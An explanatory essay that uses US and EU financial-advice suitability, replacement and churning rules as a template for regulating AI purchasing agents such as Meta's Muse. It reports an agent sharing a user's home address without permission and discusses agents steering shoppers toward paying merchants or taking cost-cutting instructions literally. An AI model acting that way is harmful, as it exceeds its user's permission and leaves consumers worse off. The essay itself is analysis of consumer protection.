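# Suitability rules from financial advice as a template for AI purchasing agents

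## What are suitability rules, and what do AI purchasing agents do?

Suitability rules require people who recommend financial products to have a reasonable basis for believing that a product fits the particular customer. They must consider the customer's whole situation, including income, debts, age, existing investments, when the customer will need the money, and how large a loss the customer could bear. American regulators developed these rules over about a century because they kept seeing advisers improve one number that the customer could see, such as the premium on an insurance policy, while leaving the customer worse off in ways that number did not reflect.

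An AI purchasing agent selects goods or services for a consumer, and may also order and pay for them. The company that runs the agent, its operator, may earn money from the agent's purchases. Several large technology companies released these agents to the public in 2025 and 2026, and advertise them partly as a way to save money.

### How commission sets an adviser against a client

People use the word "adviser" for several occupations that US law treats separately. A broker buys and sells securities (shares, bonds, funds) for customers, gives advice as part of the sale, and traditionally earns a commission on each trade. An investment adviser charges for the advice itself, most often a yearly percentage of the money under management. An insurance agent sells policies for one or more insurers, which pay the agent a share of the premium. One person may hold more than one of these licences,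 and clients cannot tell from a title like "wealth manager" which kind of professional they are dealing with.

The conflict is clearest in life insurance, where insurers pay most of the commission at the start. Suppose an insurer pays an agent 70% of the first year's premium and 5% of each later one. If a client keeps an old policy at $1,000 a year, the agent earns $50 that year. If the agent persuades the client to replace it with a new policy at $900, the agent earns $630. The client does save $100 a year, but may lose benefits of the old policy that are worth far more. The extra $580 gives the agent a reason not to dwell on that loss.

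Other forms of payment create conflicts of interest too. An investment adviser who charges 1% a year loses $1,000 of annual income when a client withdraws $100,000 to pay off a mortgage, even if that is the sensible choice. But commission favors change in particular, because an adviser who depends on it earns little or nothing when the right advice is to leave everything alone.

Clients often can't recognize bad advice, even years later, so they don't know to take their business elsewhere. A gap in a life insurance policy goes unnoticed until someone makes a claim. Investment results depend on luck as well as the quality of the advice, and a client whose fund rose 8% in a good year has no obvious cause for complaint, though a cheaper fund with the same risk might have risen 9%. Most importantly, the client never sees what would have happened with different advice. Economists call services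 like this "credence goods" because the buyer has to take the quality on trust both before and after paying. Car repair and dentistry are other examples. Reputation does a poor job of disciplining sellers in such markets, which is a large part of the case for regulating them.

### Suitability, best interest and fiduciary duty

Regulators have responded with standards that vary in strictness. Brokers and insurance agents take on a duty when they make a recommendation, meaning advice specific enough to act on, such as telling a client to sell one fund and buy another. A general remark that people should save for retirement does not create a duty.

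Suitability is the least demanding of the standards for financial advice. The adviser must have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation fits the customer's profile, which covers their needs, means, time horizon and tolerance for loss. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, wrote the best-known version.

The best interest standard is stricter than suitability. The recommendation must serve the customer's interest, and advisers may not put their own interest first. Since June 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest has held brokers to this standard when they make recommendations to retail customers. Most states have adopted similar rules for annuity sellers.

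A fiduciary duty is a legal duty of loyalty and care owed to someone who relies on you to act for them. Investment advisers, like lawyers, owe this duty to their clients.

An example shows how the standards differ. A retired teacher has $100,000 to invest and wants moderate risk. Two funds hold nearly the same mix of shares and bonds, but one costs 0.2% a year ($200) and the other costs 1.2% ($1,200) and pays the broker a commission. Under a bare suitability test, the broker may well be able to recommend the more expensive fund, since it fits the teacher's profile about as well as the cheaper one. Under the best interest standard, the broker has to consider cost and the reasonably available alternatives, and needs a reason to recommend the more expensive fund that is based on the teacher's interests. An investment adviser with a fiduciary duty would also need such a reason, and in a continuing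 relationship would have to reconsider the recommendation if the fund stopped fitting the teacher's needs.

Fiduciary duty also covers conduct unrelated to whether a recommendation suits the client. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, gives the example of a lawyer who trades stocks on information learned from a client. The lawyer has breached the duty of loyalty whether or not the client loses anything. An investment adviser can often keep a conflict of interest, though, by disclosing it fully and getting the client's informed consent. Lawyers still disagree about how much this duty differs from the best interest standard.

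### What purchasing agents did by late 2026

A purchasing agent typically runs on the same kind of language model as a chatbot, but it takes a goal and works through the steps rather than returning text and waiting. It opens websites, fills in forms, compares what it finds and remembers the user's preferences from one task to the next.

The most widely used new example is Muse, which Meta (2026) launched in the United States in September. Muse can browse, negotiate and check out, and Meta's announcement includes "lowering a bill" among its tasks. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that by October 21 more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200, well above a small trial order. These are Meta's own figures,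 which Zuckerberg, its chief executive, gave on an earnings call, and the number of agents set up doesn't show how many people use them regularly.

OpenAI reached the same point less directly. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in autumn 2025, soon backed away from it, and by March 2026 was offering a redesigned tool for finding and comparing products. On November 13, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a feature that restored payment by letting the company's personal agents, named dots, buy things for US subscribers to its Pro plan. Amazon has had an agent named Buy for Me since April 2025, which buys goods from other retailers' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. Google, Walmart and Uber also have shopping agents.

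People let these systems do little alone at the moment of payment. Muse presents the total and waits for the user's approval. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items, picks a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan, though OpenAI wants its agents to have more control eventually, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). Consumers seem to prefer the caution. In a *Vogue Business* survey cited in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026), only 31% of respondents said they would hand their shopping to an agent, and 72% would not share card details with one.

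Users delegate much more before payment. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) follows Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston who asked Muse to clear out his old emails. Muse found that a store had cut the price of shirts he had just bought, and when the store refused a price match, it drafted a request for an exception. Lindsey got $54.11 back. He later had Muse phone companies to cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price for another, which saved him about $500 a year. Another user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission.

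Approval at checkout is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the agent has made most of the decision by the time the approval screen appears. The user approves one item at one price and, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, may never see the options the agent rejected or the reasoning behind its choice.

Some of the options are missing because retailers have blocked the agents. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse in September, after asking Meta to remove Amazon's store from the service, and cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon complained that Muse took customers' login details and shopped without identifying itself as an agent. Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon is working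 to block agents from Google and OpenAI too, and suggests another motive: Amazon took in $68 billion from advertising last year, and agents don't spend time looking at sponsored listings. eBay has also moved to restrict independent agents, according to Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents*. Shopify, whose software runs many small online shops, has welcomed Muse, and Walmart, Best Buy, Sephora and Expedia have signed up with Meta. A Muse user who asks for the best price on a kettle therefore gets an answer that leaves out Amazon, the largest online shop in the market.

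Agents still account for a small share of retail traffic. That share is growing fast, but the figures come mostly from firms that sell bot-detection tools. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reported that one of these firms, Cheq, recorded a hundredfold rise over 45 days. Another, DataDome, found that agent traffic to retailers rose 47% on Black Friday, compared with 28% for human shoppers. Cheq's and DataDome's figures for agent growth differ so much that only the upward direction is reliable.

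### Who pays the operator

Muse is free for most uses. Meta plans to charge the merchant a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale, and Zuckerberg expects it to bring in more per user than the several hundred dollars a year that Meta already earns from each American on its apps. In structure this is a commission. The technology writer Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, calls the fee "a big problem" and tests it on his own habits. He books flights directly with airlines and most hotels through Hotels.com, while Expedia pays Meta; which way will Muse lean when he asks for a trip? (Hotels.com belongs to Expedia's parent company, so the flights make his point better than the hotels do.)

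OpenAI is initially taking no cut of purchases, according to a CNBC report relayed in *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026). For now it makes money from its agents through subscriptions, and the plan that includes dots costs $100. This looks more like an investment adviser's fee than a broker's commission, although OpenAI could add a merchant fee later. Amazon has different incentives. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that it gains by keeping shoppers inside its app, by collecting data on what they buy from competitors, and potentially by steering them towards its advertisers. Steering means moving shoppers towards an option because it pays. Amazon does not tell users how its agent weighs its own products against others.

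Proving that agents steer shoppers requires experiments on what the agents choose, since an incentive to steer is not proof. Product design can also narrow a shopper's choice without any intent to steer. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants*, describes a reported instruction file that limits Muse to three web stores per request and has it favour familiar names. The limit may only be there to save computing costs, since Muse is expensive to run. It would help large merchants either way, and the shopper could not tell whether it was meant to save money or to steer.

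### The phone bill

Nearly all the praise for these agents, and much of the criticism, is about how much money they save. Lindsey's figure is $500 a year. TechRadar's *Meta's chief AI officer says its Muse AI can save you $1,000* reports a saving of $35. Like a lower insurance premium, these savings are easy to check and pleasant to receive.

For example, a household that pays $120 a month for two phone lines with no contract might tell its agent to cut the bill. The agent finds two offers. The household's current carrier has a slightly smaller plan for $95, on the same network and still with no contract. A rival offers $85 with a two-year contract, but its signal is poor in the room where one of the two adults works. The agent picks the rival because it was told to cut the bill and $85 is the lower price. The household sees that it will save $35 a month and approves.

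Ten months later, the dropped calls have become unbearable and the household leaves. It has saved $350 but pays $400 in exit fees, at $200 a line, and has to switch again. Meta's payment partner covers lost parcels, price drops and returns on eligible Muse purchases, but that is not much help with a phone contract. The household is also unlikely to blame the agent, because the bill did go down, the handset might be at fault, and nobody saw the $95 plan.

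If the rival carrier pays the operator for each new customer, the case is almost exactly like the insurance agent's, because the operator earns money only when the household switches. But the household would end up with the bad contract even without the fee, because the purchasing agent followed an instruction that named only one number out of the several things the household cared about. An insurance agent who sells a bad replacement policy usually knows, or ought to know, what the client is losing. A purchasing agent can do the same damage without a conflict of interest, by taking the request literally.

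Financial regulators have long dealt with this kind of harm. They have had to define it, measure it, and decide what an adviser must find out and compare before giving advice. How much of that work can we use in setting purchasing agents' objectives, auditing their behaviour and defining their operators' legal duties, and where does the comparison with a human adviser fail?

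## Why did regulators restrict replacing one insurance policy with another?

Replacement means giving up an existing policy, investment or contract to take a new one. Life insurance agents always have a reason to recommend it, because they earn a large commission in a new policy's first year. American states have legislated against the worst forms of replacement since at least 1906. The laws try to make sure that somebody adds up what the client will lose before the client signs. States never banned replacement itself, with good reason, since some old policies are poor value and a client who has quit smoking can often buy the same cover for less.

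### What the client loses

Part of the loss comes from the commission, which the insurer pays upfront and recovers from later premiums. Policies that build up savings therefore usually carry a surrender charge, a fee for cashing in early that shrinks to zero over several years. A client who replaces such a policy in its early years pays that charge, and so in effect pays off the first agent's commission. The new insurer then has its own commission to recover, and a new surrender period begins.

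Clients who replace a policy can also lose advantages that depend on when they bought it. During the first two years of a life insurance policy, the insurer can usually contest a claim, and may refuse to pay if it finds a mistake in the application, such as a heart test the client forgot to mention. Someone who replaces an eight-year-old policy faces that risk again. Premiums also depend on the client's age and health at purchase. A client who bought at 40 and replaces at 52 pays a 52-year-old's price, and one who has developed diabetes in between may pay far more. Some old policies also guarantee a minimum return on savings, say 4% a year, that insurers stopped offering when interest rates fell.

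All this makes a lower premium on a replacement policy a little suspicious. The client in the earlier example cut a $1,000 premium to $900 despite being older than when the first policy began. The client can't tell from the premium alone whether insurers now charge less for the same cover or the new policy provides less. It may, for example, end at 70 and build no savings, while the old one ran for life.

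### Twisting and the Armstrong investigation

Twisting means using a misleading comparison to persuade a policyholder to replace a policy. It came to wide public attention in 1905, when a committee of the New York legislature under Senator William Armstrong investigated the life insurance companies. *Life Insurance in the United States through World War I* (Sharon Ann Murphy, 2002) lists twisting among the abuses that the committee found the companies had condoned. Agents disparaged rival firms to get customers to give up their policies and buy new ones. The committee also criticized companies for encouraging customers to let policies lapse. Many policies then held back dividends for as long as 20 years, and customers who left early forfeited them. When a customer switched, the old insurer could therefore keep the dividends while the new agent earned a commission.

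New York responded in 1906 with laws that limited twisting and prohibited the deferred dividends. Murphy dates these laws to 1907, but the official volume is titled *Acts Of The Legislature Passed At The Session Of 1906*. Nineteen other states passed similar laws. New York's laws also applied outside the state, because a 1901 rule required any life insurer doing business in New York to follow its law everywhere else the insurer operated.

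Later statutes differed on how misleading a comparison had to be before it was illegal. North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act to Define "Twisting" with Respect to Insurance Policies* (1961) limited the offense to willful and material misrepresentation that deceives the policyholder. Montana's broader 1959 ban, printed in Montana Code Annotated's *Twisting prohibited* (2005), also covers "incomplete comparisons". Suppose an agent shows a client two premiums, $1,000 and $900, but leaves out that the cheaper policy ends at 70. The agent has told no lie and would probably escape the North Carolina definition, but the omission violates Montana's ban. The household in the phone example also approved a comparison that was accurate but incomplete.

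Montana's ban also covers misleading a client into keeping a policy. The old insurer's agent has a commission to protect and can mislead the client as easily as the new insurer's agent can.

New York's current statute, published by the New York State Senate as *Misrepresentations, misleading statements and incomplete comparisons by insurers*, bans insurers from using incomplete comparisons to get someone to surrender a policy. Nobody may presume that the policyholder knew what the policy contained, so an insurer can't defend itself by saying the client could have read it. An insurer that knowingly breaks the law also owes a penalty equal to the premium or other payment it received, and the injured client can sue for it.

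### Notices, waiting periods and the old insurer

A ban on misleading statements is hard to enforce when they were spoken in a client's home, so states added a procedure that leaves a record. Under a 1972 rule of the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, the applicant signed a statement about whether the new policy would replace an old one and received a printed warning. The new insurer had to notify the old insurer immediately and send it details of the proposed policy.

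The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators write model rules for their states to adopt, has a similar procedure in its model rule on replacement. The agent must ask about existing policies and go through a notice with the client about what replacement might cost, which both must sign. The procedure depends on honest answers, and some agents have faced penalties for falsifying the form. The client has 30 days to return the new policy for a refund. A refund alone may leave the client with no insurance, so New York requires a 60-day period in which the client can return the new policy and get the old one back.

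The most useful step in this procedure is notifying the old insurer, which knows exactly what the old policy provides and has a financial reason to point out whatever the agent's comparison omitted. The old insurer also has a reason to defend a bad policy, and one objection to replacement rules is that they protect established insurers from competition. This objection has some merit, because every form and delay discourages good replacements along with bad ones, and the old insurer would like to stop both. But the client at least hears from two sellers with opposite interests instead of only one.

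### Prudential

Notifying the old insurer does little when it is also the new insurer. At Prudential, then the largest life insurer in the United States, customers complained that agents had persuaded them to use the savings in an old Prudential policy to pay for a new, larger one. The agents told them the new policy would cost little or nothing. When the savings ran out, the customers had to start paying or risk losing their insurance. The insurance industry calls this churning, though securities regulators use the word slightly differently.

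Regulators from about 30 states formed a task force in 1995 and reported in July 1996. They faulted Prudential for failing to supervise and discipline its agents, and the company accepted a fine of $35 million and a plan to compensate customers. A class action covering more than eight million people who had bought policies between 1982 and 1995 then enlarged the plan. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the settlement in 1998 (*In re Prudential Insurance Company America Sales Practice Litigation*). Compensation eventually cost the company more than $2 billion.

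Customers overlooked the cost of replacing a policy because they watched their monthly payments, which hardly changed. The cost came out of savings they seldom checked. Rival insurers had no reason to warn them either.

Under the NAIC's replacement model, a sale now counts as a replacement if the client pays for the new policy by withdrawing or borrowing from an old one, even if the old policy stays in force. The model presumes that a withdrawal or loan is connected to the new policy if it happens within four months before that policy starts or 13 months after. Insurers must also monitor how often each of their agents replaces policies. ThinkAdvisor's *NAIC Approves Annuity and SOX Models* (2006) reports a narrower amendment from June 2006. When a client converts temporary life insurance into another policy from a company in the same group, the model treats the conversion as a dealing with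 a single insurer.

### A 5% bonus that costs $5,400

Much of the later rule-making concerns annuities. The client gives an insurer a sum of money, usually for retirement, and the insurer lets it grow and can later turn it into a regular income. In a variable annuity, the growth depends on investment funds that the client chooses. Annuities have surrender charges, and sellers often earn a commission of several percent, so sellers have the same temptation to replace them as they do with life insurance, but with larger sums involved.

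Suppose a client has $100,000 in a variable annuity, and a broker recommends exchanging it for a new one that adds a 5% bonus on the first day. The old annuity has a 6% surrender charge, and the new one's yearly fees are 0.6 percentage points higher. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example leaves out investment growth and the fees that both annuities share.

| | Keep the old annuity | Exchange it |
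|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| After the 6% surrender charge | $100,000 | $94,000 |
| After the 5% bonus | $100,000 | $98,700 |
| After seven years of the extra fees | $100,000 | about $94,600 |

The client starts $1,300 behind and, assuming no investment growth, ends up about $5,400 behind. If the investments earned 5% a year before the extra fees, the final gap would be more than $7,000.

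The bonus makes the client's loss hard to see. The $4,700 appears as a gift on the new insurer's first statement, while the surrender charge appears on the old insurer's last one. A client who compares the two percentages will think the exchange costs 1%, or $1,000, but the new insurer calculates the bonus on the remaining $94,000, so the true figure is $1,300. Most of the loss comes later, at about $50 a month, as a fee that the insurer deducts from the account without sending a bill. The bonus would have to be about 11% for the client to break even after seven years. The insurer can afford the bonus because it collects the higher fees for years, and the new surrender charge makes it expensive to leave. If the insurer also pays the broker a 6% commission on the $94,000, the broker earns $5,640, slightly more than the client loses.

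Timing matters as much as the product here. If the client waited until the old surrender charge had run out, the same bonus would bring the starting value to $105,000, and about $100,700 would remain after seven years of higher fees. The exchange would then be roughly neutral instead of bad, even though the new annuity is the same. A regulator who looked only at whether the new annuity suited this client would miss the problem.

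### What brokers must check before an exchange

A variable annuity is a security as well as an insurance product, so brokers who sell it must follow FINRA's rules. FINRA's predecessor, NASD, proposed a special rule for these sales in *Notice to Members 04-45* (2004). The first parts took effect in May 2008, and the consolidated version, Rule 2330, took effect on February 8, 2010, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 10-05* (2010). The full text is in FINRA's *Members' Responsibilities Regarding Deferred Variable Annuities*.

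The broker must first try to find out the client's circumstances, including age, income, existing investments and life insurance, tax status, what the annuity is for, and how soon the client might need the money. The broker then needs a reasonable basis to believe that the client would benefit from features particular to annuities, such as tax deferral or a death benefit, and that this annuity and the funds inside it are suitable. For an exchange, the transaction as a whole must also be suitable, so the broker weighs the surrender charge, the new surrender period, any lost benefits, and any increase in fees against the improvements in the new product.

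The broker must also consider whether the client has made another exchange in the past 36 months. A single exchange that costs 1% or 2% may be defensible, but a client who makes one every two years is steadily losing money. Since the client may have used several firms, the broker must ask about exchanges elsewhere and record both the question and the answer.

After that, the broker signs a record of the reasons. A licensed supervisor then has up to seven business days after the complete application arrives to approve or reject it, and the firm can't send it to the insurer for processing until the supervisor decides. The firm must also track how often each broker makes exchanges and look into unusually high rates. A supervisor may see nothing wrong with any one of 40 applications, but notice that one broker recommends a new annuity to every client.

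In the example, the broker would have to document the 6% charge, the higher fees and the new surrender period next to the bonus. That makes the $5,400 hard to overlook, but Rule 2330 doesn't set a maximum cost or require a calculation. A broker and a supervisor who both want the sale can consider every item on the list and still approve it. FINRA has kept the rule alongside the newer best interest standard, and its *Annuities Securities Products* notes that a broker can't meet that standard by disclosure alone.

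### The NAIC's annuity model

Insurance agents who sell fixed annuities, which don't depend on the client's choice of funds, fall outside FINRA's rules. State regulators cover them through a separate NAIC model on annuity suitability. *A Brief History of the NAIC Model Laws Affecting Fixed Annuities* (Heinrich, 2014) traces this model from 2003 through revisions in June 2006 and April 2010. At first it protected only buyers aged 65 and over. The 2006 revision extended that protection to all buyers, and the 2010 revision required insurers to have every recommended sale reviewed. Insurers stayed responsible for compliance even if they hired another company to do the checking.

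The current version dates from February 13, 2020, when the full association approved a best interest standard (NAIC, 2020). By August 2025, 49 states had put the revisions into effect (NAIC, 2025). The exception is New York, which has its own best interest rule.

The revised model requires an agent who recommends a replacement to consider nearly the same costs as Rule 2330, but extends the look-back to 60 months. The agent must also consider whether the new annuity would substantially benefit the consumer, compared with the old one, over the life of the product. This is a better test than whether the new product has improvements, because it includes the years in which the client pays for them. In the example, the bonus doesn't even cover the surrender charge, so the replacement would have to offer some other substantial benefit, perhaps a guaranteed income that the client needs and the old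 annuity lacks.

The NAIC's history of the revision, in *Suitability in Annuity Transactions Model Regulation (#275)* (2020), reports that the drafters discussed at several meetings whether to apply the new rules specifically to annuities that people already owned, and decided against it. But some participants suggested that an agent would sometimes have to consider a consumer's existing insurance to give advice in the consumer's best interest. The drafters also extended the duties to people who never meet the client, if they have material control over a recommendation and receive direct compensation for it. Insurers must now eliminate certain sales incentives tied to selling specific annuities within a limited period, since these give an agent who is close to earning a reward an extra reason to recommend an exchange.

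### Europe's cost-benefit test

When a European investment firm advises a client to switch investments, it must gather information on the old investment and the new one, analyze the costs and benefits of the change, and be reasonably able to show that the benefits are greater than the costs. This requirement comes from Article 54(11) of Delegated Regulation 2017/565 (European Union, 2017), which fills in the details of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. The firm has the same responsibility when software produces the advice.

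The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, explains the calculation in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*. A firm can compare the return it expects from the new investment, after any up-front cost, with the return it expects from the old one, taking account of any exit cost. Non-monetary benefits also count, such as easier access to cash for a client with a family emergency. Before the transaction, the firm must explain to the client whether the benefits exceed the costs.

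This test wouldn't apply to the annuity exchange, because European law treats annuities as insurance. If it did, the adviser would have to name a benefit worth more than the $5,400 the exchange would cost the client. The insurance rules have a similar clause, but EIOPA's *Provisions on switching and related costs and benefits analysis* (2018), an answer from the EU's insurance authority, limits it to changing the funds inside a contract. The clause doesn't cover taking out a new contract, though advice to do so must still be suitable.

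Even for ordinary investments, firms have had trouble applying the test. ESMA (2021) reported on a review of 206 firms by 26 national regulators. The firms defined a switch differently. Most used broad definitions, but some counted only sales and purchases made at the same time, so they would not analyse advice to sell on Monday and buy on Thursday. An AI purchasing agent that cancelled one contract and signed another a few days later would raise the same difficulty. One bank exempted switches between certain funds, arguing that they usually didn't raise costs and that the client's different investment objectives would always justify any increase. Some firms' calculations could also overestimate the benefits or underestimate the costs.

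Other firms had found practical ways to close these gaps. Some prohibited advisers from splitting a sale and a purchase across different days, or blocked purchase recommendations for three to five days after advice to sell. Some generally prohibited replacing an investment that the client had held for less than a year. But at many firms, the written report to clients did not state the outcome of the cost-benefit analysis clearly enough, or got it wrong, and some advisers explained it only orally.

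## How did excessive trading come to be defined and measured?

The annuity rules require a broker to review the past 36 months of a client's exchanges, and an insurance agent the past 60, because a client can lose a lot through a series of exchanges that each looked acceptable. Share trading can do the same damage within a year, since a broker can replace a holding in minutes and there is no surrender charge to discourage it.

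A hypothetical client has $50,000 spread over five companies. A broker calls 35 times in a year, each time recommending that the client sell one holding and put the $10,000 into another company. Each switch costs about $340. The broker always has a reason, such as a new product or an analyst's upgrade, and $340 is a reasonable amount to pay for a holding that might gain $1,500. But over the year the client pays about $12,000, so the shares must gain 24% for the account to break even. A supervisor who checked the 35 recommendations one by one could have approved them all.

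Regulators require a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a series of recommended transactions, taken together, is not excessive for the customer, even if each one is suitable alone. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* calls this requirement "quantitative suitability". It grew out of more than 60 years of cases.

### The churning cases

In *E.H. Rollins & Sons* (1945), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) held that a broker is not guilty of overtrading if the customer initiates the trades. Investors are free to trade too much on their own, so anyone accusing a broker of overtrading had to show that the broker was responsible for the volume. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018) partly traces to this decision the later requirement to prove that the broker controlled the account.

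The courts then had to decide what a client could be expected to notice. In *Hecht v. Harris, Upham & Co.* (1970), the brokerage firm had sent its client a confirmation slip for every trade. The appeals court held that she could no longer complain about particular purchases, because the slips showed her what she had bought and at what price. But they did not show her that the trading as a whole was excessive, so she could still sue over that. An AI purchasing agent's approval screen likewise shows the user each purchase but not whether the purchases as a whole are excessive, although the user sees it before the purchase is made.

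The best-known decision is *Mihara v. Dean Witter & Co., Inc* (1980), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Samuel Mihara, an engineer, opened an account at Dean Witter in January 1971 with $30,000 and followed the recommendations of his broker, George Gracis. In the first year, Mihara held half of the securities for 15 days or less. By May 1973 he had lost $46,464, more than his original investment, because he had bought partly with borrowed money and had to keep adding cash as prices fell. Gracis earned $12,672 in commissions, most of it early on.

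Dean Witter's computer was supposed to flag any account with at least 15 trades or $1,000 in commissions in a month. It missed Mihara's 33 trades in March 1971 but flagged his 16 in April and 21 in May. The office manager, who received the reports and Mihara's complaints, told Mihara that he was "on top" of the account. A jury awarded Mihara $24,600 in compensation and more than $68,000 in punitive damages, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

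In Mihara v. Dean Witter, the court said a client alleging churning must prove that the trading was excessive in light of the client's investment objectives, that the broker controlled the trading, and that the broker intended to defraud the client or recklessly disregarded the client's interests. Dean Witter argued that Mihara had to prove fraudulent intent for each trade. The court called this argument "entirely without merit", because churning the account was itself the fraudulent scheme.

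### Intent

Churning requires intent and excessive trading does not, though lawyers often use the terms interchangeably. A broker who sincerely believes that rapid trading will make a client rich has not committed fraud, but can still violate the suitability rule. The federal appeals court in Boston drew this distinction in *Cody v. SEC* (2012), in a passage reproduced on Go Syfert's *Samuel Mihara v. Dean Witter & Co., Inc. & George Gracis*. The court said that a broker who trades too much for the customer's needs breaks the rule "regardless of motivation".

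Whether a rule requires proof of intent has limited effect in court because, as Brown (1996) notes in *Churning*, most courts infer intent once the client has proved control and excessive trading. It would matter more for a purchasing agent. Under a rule with no intent requirement, a regulator could show that a series of purchases was excessive without having to decide what the software intended.

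Occasionally there is direct evidence of what a broker was doing. In the Seventh Circuit's *Costello v. Oppenheimer & Co., Inc.* (1983), a broker had written to his branch manager that his partner "churned" clients' accounts whenever he left the office. The client, Thomas Costello, presented no expert witness and none of the usual statistics. The court still upheld the finding of churning, since no single test or formula decides the question. But because the evidence was thin, it did not let the jury's $97,000 award stand, and gave Costello a choice between $15,065.92 in commissions and a new trial.

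### The two ratios

The usual statistics are the turnover rate and the cost-to-equity ratio. The turnover rate is the total of purchases in a year divided by the average amount invested. In the example, the broker bought $350,000 of shares in an account that averaged $50,000:

$350,000 ÷ $50,000 = 7

On average, the broker replaced the whole portfolio seven times. If the period is shorter than a year, the analyst annualizes the figure, so purchases of $175,000 in six months would also give a turnover rate of 7.

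Authorities differ on what "invested" means. FINRA quotes a definition from a 1999 SEC decision that uses the client's net investment, which excludes loans. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ralph Calabro, Jason Konner, and Dimitrios Koutsoubos* (2015) uses average equity, which is the account's value after repaying any loans. The choice can decide a close case. If the client had put in $60,000 and trading losses had reduced average equity to $50,000, the turnover rate would be 5.8 on net investment and 7 on equity.

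The cost-to-equity ratio is the year's trading costs divided by average equity:

$12,000 ÷ $50,000 = 24%

This is the return the account must earn to break even. If the shares gained 10%, the client would make $5,000 on them but pay $12,000 in costs, losing $7,000. Analysts also differ on which costs to count. Brown prefers to measure trading by commissions alone, because a client can owe interest on a loan without trading. In one account he examined, commissions came to 56% of equity a year, and interest and fees brought the total to 87%.

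Courts also look for in-and-out trading, in which a broker sells all or part of a portfolio, reinvests the money in other securities, and then sells those too. FINRA describes this pattern, when it occurs over a short period, as a "hallmark" of excessive trading that can prove a violation by itself. This test doesn't rely on an average, so it still detects a burst of trading in an otherwise quiet account.

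### Where six and 20% come from

A turnover rate of 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% generally indicates excessive trading. The example exceeds both.

Neither number comes from research into how much trading helps investors. Brown traces the figure of six to an unsigned 1967 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, which surveyed SEC cases and concluded that replacing a portfolio more than once every two months was likely to count as excessive. The article warned that its figures could not be a firm guide. Courts repeated the number, and *Mihara* helped make it standard, although that opinion relied on *Hecht*, where the account had turned over between 8 and 11.5 times in nearly seven years, or less than twice a year.

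Lawyers later expanded the turnover threshold of 6 into a scale, on which a rate above 2 is active trading, a rate of 4 raises a presumption that the trading is excessive, and a rate above 6 is conclusive proof that it is. Actual decisions depend heavily on the client, as these examples from FINRA's notice and the SEC's *Calabro* opinion show.

| Decision | Client's aims | Turnover rate | Cost-to-equity ratio | Excessive? |
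|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Simpson* (2002) | Conservative | As low as 2.10 | About 12% to 18% in several accounts | Yes |
| *Cody* (2011) | Conservative, for retirement | 3.21 | 8.7% | Yes |
| *Calabro* (2015) | Moderate risk at most | 8 | 22.9% | Yes |
| *Zandford* (1989) | Highly speculative, able to bear losses | 9.6 | Not given | No |

In 1978, a federal court in New York even refused to rule out that a turnover rate of 1.84 could be excessive. *Zandford* is the outlier at the other end, but a broker would be unwise to rely on it, because it was decided by a district committee of FINRA's predecessor and FINRA stresses its "unique facts".

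A turnover cutoff of six is generous to brokers compared with what professional investors do. Brown reports a 1990 survey by Winslow and Anderson in which the average mutual fund had a turnover rate of 0.8. Fund managers earn no commission on trades, so their rate is some guide to how much trading is worth doing. Winslow and Anderson argued that a rate of about 3 should leave little room for dispute that trading is excessive. But fund data don't produce an obvious cutoff. In *Churning*, McCann (2001) examined 613 growth funds with an average turnover rate of 0.90. The cutoff for abnormal turnover was 2.6 if the rates were assumed to follow a bell curve, but 4.3 once he allowed for the few funds that trade a great deal. He adds that funds pay much less per trade than households do, so a rate that makes sense for a fund may still be too high for a household.

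A better argument for a limit on costs starts from expected returns. Brown proposed 12% for an ordinary investment account because that was roughly the long-run average yearly return on American shares. A client who pays more than 12% a year in commissions can't reasonably expect to make money. FINRA's notice draws a similar line from case law, describing cost ratios above 12% as generally strong evidence of excessive trading. But even 12% is lenient, since a client who only breaks even has taken a year of market risk for no gain.

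### Who controlled the account?

For decades, regulators also had to prove that the broker controlled the account. This was easy if the client, like Costello, had signed a document that let the broker trade without asking. More often the client approved each trade, so the regulator had to show "de facto" control, meaning the client routinely followed the broker's advice because the client couldn't evaluate it.

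*Calabro* shows what such an argument involved. Dudley Wayne Williams was a retired professor who had held his investments for an average of ten years. In 2007, at age 70, he moved his savings to Ralph Calabro, a broker in New Jersey. Between December 2008 and November 2009, Calabro made 271 purchases and sales in the account. The account's value fell from about $2 million to $550,000, mostly through trading losses, and Williams paid $297,515 in commissions and fees.

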